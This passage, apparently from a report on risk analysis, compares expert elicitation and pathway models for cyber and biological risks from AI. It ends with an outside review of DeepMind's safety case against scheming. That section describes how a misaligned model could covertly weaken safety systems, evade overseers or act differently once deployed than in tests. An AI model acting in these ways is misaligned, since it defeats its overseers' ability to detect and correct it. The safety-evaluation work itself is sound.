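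Consistent ratings would not necessarily be accurate. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, notes that there has been no ground truth for CVSS scores, and that the formula represents the opinion of the experts who maintain it. Some raters also work backwards from an overall impression, so their scores only appear to be calculated. One admitted to choosing an arbitrary answer to force the score down to "low". According to the system's own documentation, CVSS measures severity, not risk. The score is not a probability, so an analyst can't simply attach it to a branch of an attack tree, but 56% of the raters used CVSS in risk assessments.

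### Attackers who respond to defences

A valve that sticks once in 1,000 demands will keep sticking at about that rate however engineers change the pump next to it, though wear and maintenance may change the rate. Attackers, by contrast, intend to cause harm and can change their plans when a defence gets in the way.

Suppose attackers can choose between two routes into a firm. The first works 30% of the time and the second 20%, so they all take the first, and the firm's records contain no attacks by the second. The firm then improves its defences until the first route works only 3% of the time. The attackers switch to the second route, so their success rate falls to 20%, rather than the 3% it would have reached if they had kept to the first. An analyst who had estimated the two routes from past incidents would have described those incidents accurately but greatly overestimated the effect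 of the new defences.

Attack trees also go out of date when defenders fix weaknesses. Meland and colleagues mention that testers once found ways to cheat by exploiting weaknesses in the exam software, but its developers had since improved it. CVSS allows for such changes by separating a weakness's permanent qualities from those that vary over time, such as whether a fix is available. Only 55% of the raters in Wunder and colleagues' survey used the optional scores for qualities that change over time or differ between organisations.

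Two analysts can therefore disagree because one has older information about the attackers or the defences, even if both were right when they drew their trees. Dating the trees would make this easy to spot. It also helps to recalculate a tree after each new defence, assuming that attackers will take the best remaining route, as Schneier did when higher pay made threats cheaper than bribes. This only works for routes that someone has drawn, and if a defence closes all of them, attackers have a reason to look for a route that isn't in the tree.

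## How far biosecurity experts agree on paths to an attack

When the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied reactor-style risk analysis to bioterrorism, it ran into the problem that attackers respond to defences. In 2006 it completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with each. It then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. Since then, researchers have surveyed biosecurity experts several times, most recently about AI. The experts disagree widely about the danger, but few of the surveys could show whether they had different paths to an attack in mind or only gave different estimates for the same paths.

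### An event tree with a billion paths

DHS's analysts modeled an attack as an event tree with 17 stages, from the start of a plot to the authorities' response. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) counts about a billion possible paths through it. But the analysts solved the tree separately for each agent, and many paths ended early because the plot failed or the authorities stopped it. The largest of the 28 trees had 192,928 scenarios, and one had 1,184.

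Experts supplied the probabilities, and most of them worked for Battelle, the contractor that carried out the assessment. For each outcome, a group of experts agreed on one expected value. The consensus figures don't show who disagreed or why, so nobody can now tell whether the group's members saw the same bottleneck. An expert who would have divided an attack into different stages also had no obvious place to record that.

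The size of the model made it hard to check. One stage allowed for repeated attacks. If attackers have a probability λ of succeeding again after each success, the expected number of successes, including the first, is 1 + λ + λ² + …, or 1/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9 this is 10. According to the National Research Council, the assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the formula in Battelle's later briefing gave 91. The model multiplied deaths by this number, so both errors directly affected the result.

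DHS also reported each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents, without reporting the total. The review committee pointed out that if a defence cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the reported figures would change. For the same reason, two groups of experts could have differed a hundredfold in their estimates of the overall danger and still produced the same rankings.

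### Fixed probabilities for an attacker who chooses

The committee mainly objected that DHS treated terrorists' decisions like random equipment failures. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than previously thought, the model's estimate of deaths would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The committee wanted DHS to derive such probabilities from an analysis of what attackers want and can see. It recommended that DHS model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe US defences, and accepted that this would give a conservative estimate of risk.

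A hypothetical burglary shows why this is a structural matter. Each night a guard picks one of a building's two doors at random and leaves it unlocked. An analyst assumes that the burglar has a 50% chance of trying each door and that each door has a 50% chance of being open, and so calculates the chance of a break-in as 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. But a burglar who watches the guard gets in every time. All four of the analyst's probabilities are correct as averages, but the analyst wrongly treated the burglar's choice as independent of which door is open.

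Five of the committee's members made a further argument in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the same method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of the Twin Towers as targets and of planes as weapons, and multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is less convincing, because any single path out of a billion should have a tiny probability, and the total risk is the sum over all of them.

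Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended event trees in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, but thought that no single method was likely to be enough. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that attackers often know things analysts don't, and that analysts can't produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on this knowledge.

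The burglary example supports Brown and Cox's argument against multiplying fixed probabilities, but it doesn't rule out event trees. An analyst can get the right answer by adding an earlier step in which the burglar either sees the guard or doesn't, but only if the analyst realises that the burglar might be watching.

### Surveys of likelihood and of likely attackers

In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) surveyed 59 US experts to assess how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security, as a first step towards judging the security risks of research. They used the Delphi method, with two anonymous rounds of questions and feedback. Boddie's slides on the study, *Assessing the Biological Threat*, report "large disagreement" about the threat and widely varying opinions on which actors were most and least likely to attack.

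Disagreement about who would carry out an attack is partly disagreement about which steps the attack would involve. A government has money, buildings and trained staff, so the likelihood in a tree for a state attack would depend mainly on whether its leaders decide to attack. A tree for a lone attacker would need more steps for acquiring skills and avoiding the police. But if a survey has separate questions about likelihood and actors, and reports only a group summary for each, readers can't tell how far disagreement about actors explains disagreement about likelihood. Two experts could both answer 10% while one was thinking of states and the other of individuals.

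In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about AI. It also asked 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had reached various capabilities. The Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these medians for the experts:

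| Assumption | Median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Conditional questions like these show more about how experts think an attack could happen than a single forecast does. The median expert apparently thought that a lack of knowledge or skill was holding some attackers back, and that safeguards could restore most of that barrier. But medians can't show whether most of the panel shared this view. Some experts may have expected no change because they thought something else was holding attackers back. The error bars in the summary show how uncertain the median is, not how far apart the experts were.

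### Eleven reviewers and one model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, asked reviewers about each step separately. His model covers epidemics caused by attacks from individuals or groups of up to five people, and has six parameters: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, rising to about 1% if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning.

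Six subject experts and five superforecasters then filled in the same model. For some parameters, one reviewer's 5th-to-95th percentile range did not overlap with another's. Yet the medians for the whole group were close to Righetti's, at 0.1% a year without AI help and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

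Because everyone used the same six parameters, most disagreements could only appear as different numbers. Reviewers could depart from the model in a final "all things considered" estimate, and several did, though the model usually approximated their answers well. They could also enter different values for different types of attacker, which revealed a structural disagreement about which steps depend on each other. Righetti had assumed that an attack was equally likely to become an epidemic whoever carried it out, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought the likelihood depended on the attacker. The form gave reviewers no way to record that they were more worried about governments.

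Righetti also varied two of the model's parameters for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when the share who could make a virus rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when the share who would attempt an attack rose to one in a million. When both rose, expected deaths exceeded 100,000 a year. The two could be linked, since AI that made an attack easier might tempt more people to try. An analyst who changed one parameter at a time would then miss most of the increase.

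### Whether information or hands-on skill is the limiting step

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that no single technical barrier stops every attempt, and that several imperfect barriers work together. Others put more weight on one barrier. Participants at a workshop described in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson and colleagues, 2014) cited the failures of past weapons programmes as evidence that attackers need *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire through practice and can't get from written instructions. The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* similarly argues that organisation and expertise are real obstacles, according to a review on Eukaryote Writes Blog. Parnell and colleagues, by contrast, wrote in 2008 that the technical barriers were "not insuperable, even for small groups or individuals".

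The failures of past programmes are indirect evidence about AI, because those programmes had no AI model to consult. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that, with AI help, people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. The paper concludes that expertise, including knowledge of procedures, "can be externalized to a general-purpose model".

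This dispute changes the shape of the tree. Suppose two experts agree that, without AI, 20% of a group of would-be attackers could find the information they need, and that 5% of those would have the skill to use it. Both experts put the steps under an AND gate and get 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% of the group. An AI model then gives everyone the information. The first expert thinks skill comes only from training and practice, so the share rises to 5%. The second thinks the model can also coach people through practical work, and adds coaching as a second branch under the skill step, using an OR gate. If coaching would be enough for half of the group, independently of their training, the share rises to 1 − (0.95 × 0.5), or 52.5%.

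The two experts agreed on every number for the risk without AI, but their estimates with AI differ by a factor of more than ten. A survey that asked only about the risk without AI would have missed this disagreement. To test the second expert's extra branch, researchers need to watch novices work in a laboratory. Testing what the model knows would not resolve the disagreement, because both experts expect it to know the material. Comparing written plans would not resolve it either. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, made such a comparison with 45 participants. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reports that teams with both a language model and the internet did not score significantly higher than teams with the internet alone, and notes that access to knowledge is only one part of the chain.

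### A laboratory trial and the forecasts of its result

Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran such a trial in 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. The novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks with minimal instructions. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

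| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, although the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The trial was also small. The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so AI's true effect could plausibly be anything from cutting the success rate to about a fifth of its level without AI to nearly tripling it. The result is evidence against a tenfold increase from the models of summer 2025, so it fits the first expert's tree better than the second's. It is much weaker evidence about the more capable models released since.

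Before they knew the result, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion dollars of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Past experience can't settle this disagreement. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of recent biological attacks sets a loose upper limit on the risk. Fifty years without an attack would only make annual probabilities above about 6% implausible.

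Different expectations about how novices would perform in the laboratory don't seem to explain most of the gap between risk estimates. Among the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of the estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about other steps, such as how many people would try, or about other routes to an outbreak. The survey's definition included accidental releases, so one forecaster could have been thinking mainly of laboratory accidents and another of terrorists.

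The forecasters' answers to a hypothetical question also suggest that they had several routes in mind. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it. If all the risk came from novices with AI, that result should raise it about fivefold. The median forecast rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, as we would expect if about a third of the risk came from such novices. For a success rate of 50%, the median was 1.3%, which implies nearly the same share. But forecasters may have doubted that success in a trial would carry over to a real attempt, and we can't tell from the medians which explanation is right.

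After learning the real result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of estimates also became notably narrower, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial result. They may have moved closer together because of the new evidence, because of someone else's argument, or because they didn't want to be far from the group. To tell these apart, the organisers could have shown some forecasters only the trial result.

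## How experts have broken down AI harms

The biosecurity forecasters mostly put numbers on other people's questions. Researchers who model AI risk try to write down the pathways to harm before estimating the risk, and since 2025 they have published several methods for doing so. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that early models have to rely heavily on expert elicitation because many AI risks have no precedent. These methods use expert judgement both to choose the pathways and to supply the numbers, but their developers' published tests deal almost entirely with the numbers.

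### An early fault tree for losing control

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree whose top event is a global catastrophe caused by *superintelligence*, AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Barrett and Baum took the tree's structure from published literature and assigned no probabilities because they thought many of the values were too uncertain.

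An AND gate joins six conditions, so the harm occurs only if all six hold. Three of them give the AI power over humanity: self-improving AI can reach superintelligence, people build such an AI, and containment fails. The other three lead it to use that power destructively: people fail to give it safe goals, it doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

Some writers Barrett and Baum cite expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to become cooperative by itself. Others replied that even a simple goal, such as playing chess well, could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources. Both camps can use this tree and would differ only in the probability they give to one condition. But the tree covers only AI that repeatedly improves itself. Someone who expects a catastrophe from AI that never does this would need to add another pathway, because changing the six numbers would not cover that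 case.

Analysts can also disagree about the top event. Barrett and Baum assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, and they acknowledged that others might disagree. For those who do, the first three of the six conditions are enough for a catastrophe. If each condition had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6% with six conditions and 12.5% with three, even if the two sides agreed on the probabilities of the first three.

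### Three current methods

Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI in 2025. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues describe how assessors work through a list covering an AI system's capabilities and knowledge, what it can act on, and the areas of life it could harm. They ask how each item could limit a harm, how the items interact, and what could go wrong if the AI were good or bad at something. They trace pathways forward from the system and backward from the harm, then place the risk in a broad band instead of giving an exact probability.

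According to Murray and colleagues, this method multiplies three probabilities to get the likelihood of a scenario: that the AI has a capability, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. The formula doesn't assume that these events are independent, as long as assessors judge each probability given the one before. It fits misuse better than AI that causes harm by itself. Murray and colleagues think the method gives a systematic but potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios.

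Their own method, developed at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, starts by narrowing the choice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks in six steps:

1. They combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave hundreds of possible scenarios. They dropped those that were unrealistic, historically rare, nearly identical to others or unlikely to be affected by AI, and kept nine. Four cybersecurity experts helped them choose.
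2. They broke each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. For the probability, they divided the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, leaving out any step whose failure would not stop the attack.
3. They estimated these values for a world without useful AI, from past incidents and other published data. One expert reviewed each model.
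4. They chose two tests to indicate how much an AI could help attackers: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities.
5. They asked experts how each value would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. They repeatedly drew values at random from the experts' ranges and combined them, which gave a distribution for the expected annual damage.

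In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) begin with the decision that a risk model is meant to inform. They write down a threshold for intolerable risk, then divide it into variables that someone could measure or estimate. They connect the variables in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Modellers can use data or expert judgement to decide where the arrows go. For each variable, they then need the probability of each of its states, given every combination of states of the variables that point to it.

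That last requirement quickly becomes hard to meet. If three variables with four states each point to a fourth variable, someone has to supply 64 sets of probabilities for it, and with five such variables the number is 1,024. This gives modellers a practical reason to leave out arrows, but whenever they do, they are claiming that one thing does not directly affect another. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues present their network as an illustration, and most of the work of filling in its probabilities is still to be done.

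| | Wisakanto and colleagues | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the pathways | Assessors, guided by a list of aspects of the AI system | The modelling team, advised by experts | Modellers, using literature, data and experts |
| What people estimate | Bands of severity and likelihood | Attackers, attempts, success at each step and damage, for several levels of AI | Each variable's probabilities, given the variables that point to it |
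| Main independence assumption | None in the formula, if assessors judge each factor given the last | Alternative routes are independent, and so are the number of attackers and the chance of success at a given level of AI | Variables without an arrow between them have no direct influence on each other |

### One phishing risk in two models

Both groups have modelled *phishing*, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get information or access. In the SaferAI scenario, an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 gets into an inbox at a small business or regional bank and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice. The model's output is the expected loss in dollars per year. In the example network from Jackson and colleagues, the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email, which depends on offensive variables, such as the AI's command of language, and defensive ones,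 such as email filtering.

Some invented numbers show how the two fit together. Suppose these are the chances that an employee opens a malicious message:

| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing message | 30% | 10% |
| Crude message | 10% | 2% |

Half of all firms have strong filters. AI raises the share of convincing messages from 20% to 80%, and the average chance given by the network rises from 8.8% to 17.2%.

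In a scenario model, opening the message is just one step towards the loss. If 1,000 criminals each make 20 attempts a year, 1% of opened messages lead to a false payment, and each payment costs $50,000, the expected annual loss is $880,000 without AI and $1.72 million with it. If AI also lets each criminal make twice as many attempts, the loss doubles to $3.44 million. The network's result stays at 17.2% because it is the probability that a single message is opened, though Jackson and colleagues list the volume of attacks as a variable for a fuller network.

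Now suppose every firm responds by installing a strong filter, which the network already includes as a variable. The chance that an employee opens a message falls to 8.4%, slightly below its level before AI. Murray and colleagues left such responses out of their first models, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anyone using a model without these responses would still report that AI had doubled the chance of success.

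These two models aren't independent analyses of the same harm, because they have different top events and Jackson and colleagues knew of SaferAI's work. Murray and colleagues suggest having many experts build models and then look for a consensus, which would be closer to the ammonia exercises. They leave this to future work because it would cost more.

### Dependence and missing routes in the SaferAI models

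At each step of an attack, SaferAI asks experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. To get the exact probability, they would have to assume that all the earlier steps succeeded. In the example of the three analysts, someone with Analyst 3's views who considered only the previous step would get 2.1% instead of 2.6%. The shortcut accounts for most of the dependence between steps in that example, but it would miss more in a longer attack. Many experts probably take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the whole attack has gone well so far, in which case the shortcut would miss nothing.

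Specifying the AI's capability also helps, because capability is the hidden factor that makes Analyst 3's steps depend on each other. Once a test has established that capability, the analyst can multiply the remaining probabilities as if they were independent. But the test has to measure the right capability. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests social engineering, so for phishing, SaferAI had to assume that an AI's hacking ability is some indication of its ability to deceive people.

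Missing pathways are harder to deal with. Modellers can add a *leak* to an OR gate, a small probability that the harm happens by a route that isn't in the model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they have not included every route. If Analyst 1 added a leak of 1%, the estimate would rise from 0.2% to 1.2%, which is what Analyst 2 got by including the fraud pathway. However, Analyst 1 would have no particular reason to choose 1%.

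SaferAI did test whether a reviewer would catch false information. The team sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons behind them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only numbers, not whether the model was complete. The team could test that by removing a pathway and seeing whether the reviewer noticed, as psychologists did with a list of reasons a car might not start.

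### What nine cybersecurity experts disagreed about

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine of them agreed to estimate how AI would change one of the nine scenarios. In this scenario, a gang of about ten criminals breaks into a small or medium-sized company, steals its data and encrypts its files, then demands a ransom. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed them in an online workshop and then estimated again.

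The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues think this may partly reflect real uncertainty about what advanced AI would mean for attacks, but they also point out that probabilities, unlike quantities, can't go above 1.

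Someone who knows their estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range. Only some of the nine experts seemed to do this. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

Like Righetti's reviewers, all nine experts filled in the same model, so any disagreement about its structure could show up only as an unusual estimate. One expert gave the same estimate for a value at every level of AI capability. The expert may have been careless, but someone who thought that AI was not the limiting factor would also answer this way. Another gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline value for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert ignored the baseline.

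Experts can also have different attacks in mind when answering the same question. If one expert imagines a stolen password and another a software flaw, their estimates for later steps may not be comparable. SaferAI asked for written reasons as well as numbers, which makes such differences easier to find.

### Language models as simulated experts

The ransomware model required each expert to estimate ten values at five levels of AI capability, with a best guess, a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. Collecting these over at least two rounds takes weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

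For the ransomware scenario, which also had human estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when a model multiplies its values. For example, halving the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage would reduce the total to an eighth. The human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

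The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI. This makes little sense, because under their instructions the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the estimates may have depended on how relevant each test problem was to the attack, or may have reflected the problems' difficulty more accurately than the researchers' own ranking did.

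By the models' estimates, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts explained the decrease by saying that AI tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that part of it came from the ranges.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is between 1 million and 100 million dollars, with a best guess of 10 million. SaferAI calculates the average of such a quantity as

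(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6,

which gives 23.5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess for an attack with AI but narrows the range to between 5 and 15 million, the average falls to 10 million. The model would then report that AI had more than halved the damage, although the best guess had not changed.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. This is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same language model with the same training data. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally accurate and that *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. Averaging them is then worth as much as averaging

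1 / [r + (1 − r)/n]

independent estimates. If r were 0.8, five simulated experts would be worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.25. Using models from several companies would be better, but those models have learned from much of the same public text and may share the same blind spots.

Murray and colleagues report two other checks. The simulated experts' estimates based on Cybench were within 3.6 percentage points of those based on BountyBench, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. In an earlier study, the simulated experts' estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. The two groups evidently differed from each other, so it is unclear which one a simulated expert should match.

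A better check would compare the simulated experts' predictions with the results of trials, as Parry and colleagues did with human forecasters. In SaferAI's tests, the language model worked from a structure that people had built, so the tests don't show whether it would have found the same pathways on its own. Jackson and colleagues worry that AI systems would be helping to judge the danger of systems much like themselves, and that more capable models might recognise such an evaluation and give biased answers.

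### The workshop on AI risk modelling

The workshop report gives the broadest picture of how researchers in this field see these problems. The 22 participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. Developers of all three methods helped write the report, so it is not an outside review. It describes the participants' views but not how many held each one.

Jackson and colleagues note that results are hard to compare, even when two groups study the same scenario, because experts have not agreed on a form of model. Experts broadly supported showing how a hazard leads to harm step by step, but they did not agree on how much detail to include. Sceptics thought detailed models could give a false impression of accuracy because there is so little data to put into them.

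Murray and colleagues see advantages in both small and large steps. Small steps are easier to match with specific tests, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert who judges a large step as a whole, such as whether attackers get into a network, can allow for routes that nobody has listed, while splitting the step into specific routes leaves those out of the estimate. At the ammonia plant, by contrast, the team that split up the truck's unloading arm got the highest figure, so more detail can raise or lower an estimate.

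Participants feared that many models give only a lower bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues think such models are still useful for comparing defences but less suitable for showing that an AI system is safe enough. However, SaferAI's models may not give a true lower bound, because they also assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't respond. Both assumptions raise the estimate, so a model that leaves out pathways could still overestimate the total risk.

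Experts agreed more about using several models instead of looking for a single best one. One reason is that different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether a system has crossed a threshold, for example, needs a different model from a company choosing between two safeguards. Another reason is that comparing models that give different results can show which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different totals but still rank the possible defences in the same order, which could be enough for a decision, though how to combine the totals is a separate problem.

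The report also discusses building models from reusable parts, such as standard lists of an attacker's steps. This would save work and make models easier to compare, but they would all leave out the same things, as analysts who use the same threat catalogue do. MITRE ATT&CK could provide such parts for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues say there is no equivalent for biological and similar weapons, manipulation or loss of control, where modellers would first have to agree on the steps.

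### How much developers publish

Outsiders can compare a developer's pathways to harm with their own only if the developer publishes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The median score was 18% overall and 16% for risk identification, which includes risk modelling. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every point would score 47% for risk identification.

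The scoring team also works at SaferAI, and its criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, so low scores are not surprising. The scores measure what companies commit to in writing. A company may have detailed unpublished risk models, but outsiders can't check them for missing pathways.

Most of the published cyber thresholds that Jackson and colleagues reviewed describe what an AI could do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. Meta's framework goes further by linking an outcome to a scenario and to the capabilities the scenario requires. One outcome is widespread economic damage from scams. In the scenario, AI runs a scam from the first contact with a victim to moving the money, for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Outsiders can question this pathway even without probabilities.

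Participants at the workshop wanted developers to share the general findings of their risk models widely, but to share detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, because the details could help attackers. Some suggested that a risk model's structure may often be more useful to others than its numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. The structure is certainly more useful to anyone checking whether the model is complete. Developers might still hesitate to publish a pathway to harm before they have a defence against it, for fear of legal trouble or damage to their reputation, so participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose such risks early.

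## What outside reviewers found in an AI safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer does not share. The argument was unusually explicit, so outsiders could check it for pathways to harm that it had missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of six reviewers found pathways to severe harm that the safety case did not rule out.

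### A claim about every pathway

DeepMind first argued that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer does not share, needs two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is *situational awareness*, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. The other is *stealth*, the ability to act without its overseers noticing. DeepMind thought basic situational awareness would be enough, but that the model would need to match the stealthiest humans. It then used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

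The first step is a claim about the structure of every pathway, including those nobody has thought of. In a fault tree, it would mean that every minimal cut set contains both capabilities. If that is true, showing that the model lacks either capability rules out all the pathways without anyone having to list them, but a single exception would invalidate the argument.

| What a pathway requires | Blocked if the model lacks only situational awareness? | Blocked if it lacks only stealth? | Blocked if it lacks both? |
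|---|---|---|---|
| Both capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

The reviewers thought all four kinds of pathway were possible. They recommended that DeepMind address those that require only one capability by showing that the model lacks both. This would not address pathways that require neither.

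### What the reviewers had to work with

The reviewers had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, and some had not worked on safety cases before. Each spent about one day a week for three months on the review, working from published documents. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers record no other response, so it is unclear which of their findings DeepMind accepts.

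DeepMind had not said what counted as severe harm, so the reviewers had to define the top event themselves. They chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's tendency to confirm its own conclusions. This approach is good for finding gaps, but it makes the overall verdict harsher than a research paper might deserve.

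### Four pathways and what they require

After reading the case separately, the reviewers brainstormed pathways together and worked out four in detail. They called the first two in the table *precursor* pathways, because these weaken the company's defences and a later model causes the harm.

| Pathway | Situational awareness | Stealth | Plausibility, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
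| A misaligned model weakens safety systems | Probably needed | Generally not needed | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI so much that oversight erodes | Not needed | Not needed | High without robust oversight |
| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Less than DeepMind assumed | Less than DeepMind assumed | Low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee mistakenly gives a model too much access or freedom | Helpful but not needed | Helpful but not needed | Moderate without further safeguards |

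The plausibility ratings are the reviewers' own judgements, and the precursor pathways are not complete routes to harm. DeepMind's case covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors for four months, while the reviewers thought deliberately weakening safety systems might take months or years to cause harm. DeepMind could reasonably say that such harm falls outside its claim, though anyone deciding whether to deploy the model would still want to know about it.

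The employee's mistake is the clearest exception, but how much it damages the case depends on the top event. Most of DeepMind's paper is about severe harm through scheming. Scheming is covert by definition, so an accident would not contradict a claim about scheming. But the claim at the top of DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which does not exclude accidents. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this broad wording deliberately, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

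Even for scheming alone, the reviewers doubted that the model would need as much of either capability as DeepMind assumed. DeepMind had mainly tested the model on its own, but a deployed model also has instructions, memory and tools, from which it can learn a lot about its situation. A model could therefore seem unaware in the tests and still be aware enough to scheme once deployed.

### The evidence for requiring both capabilities

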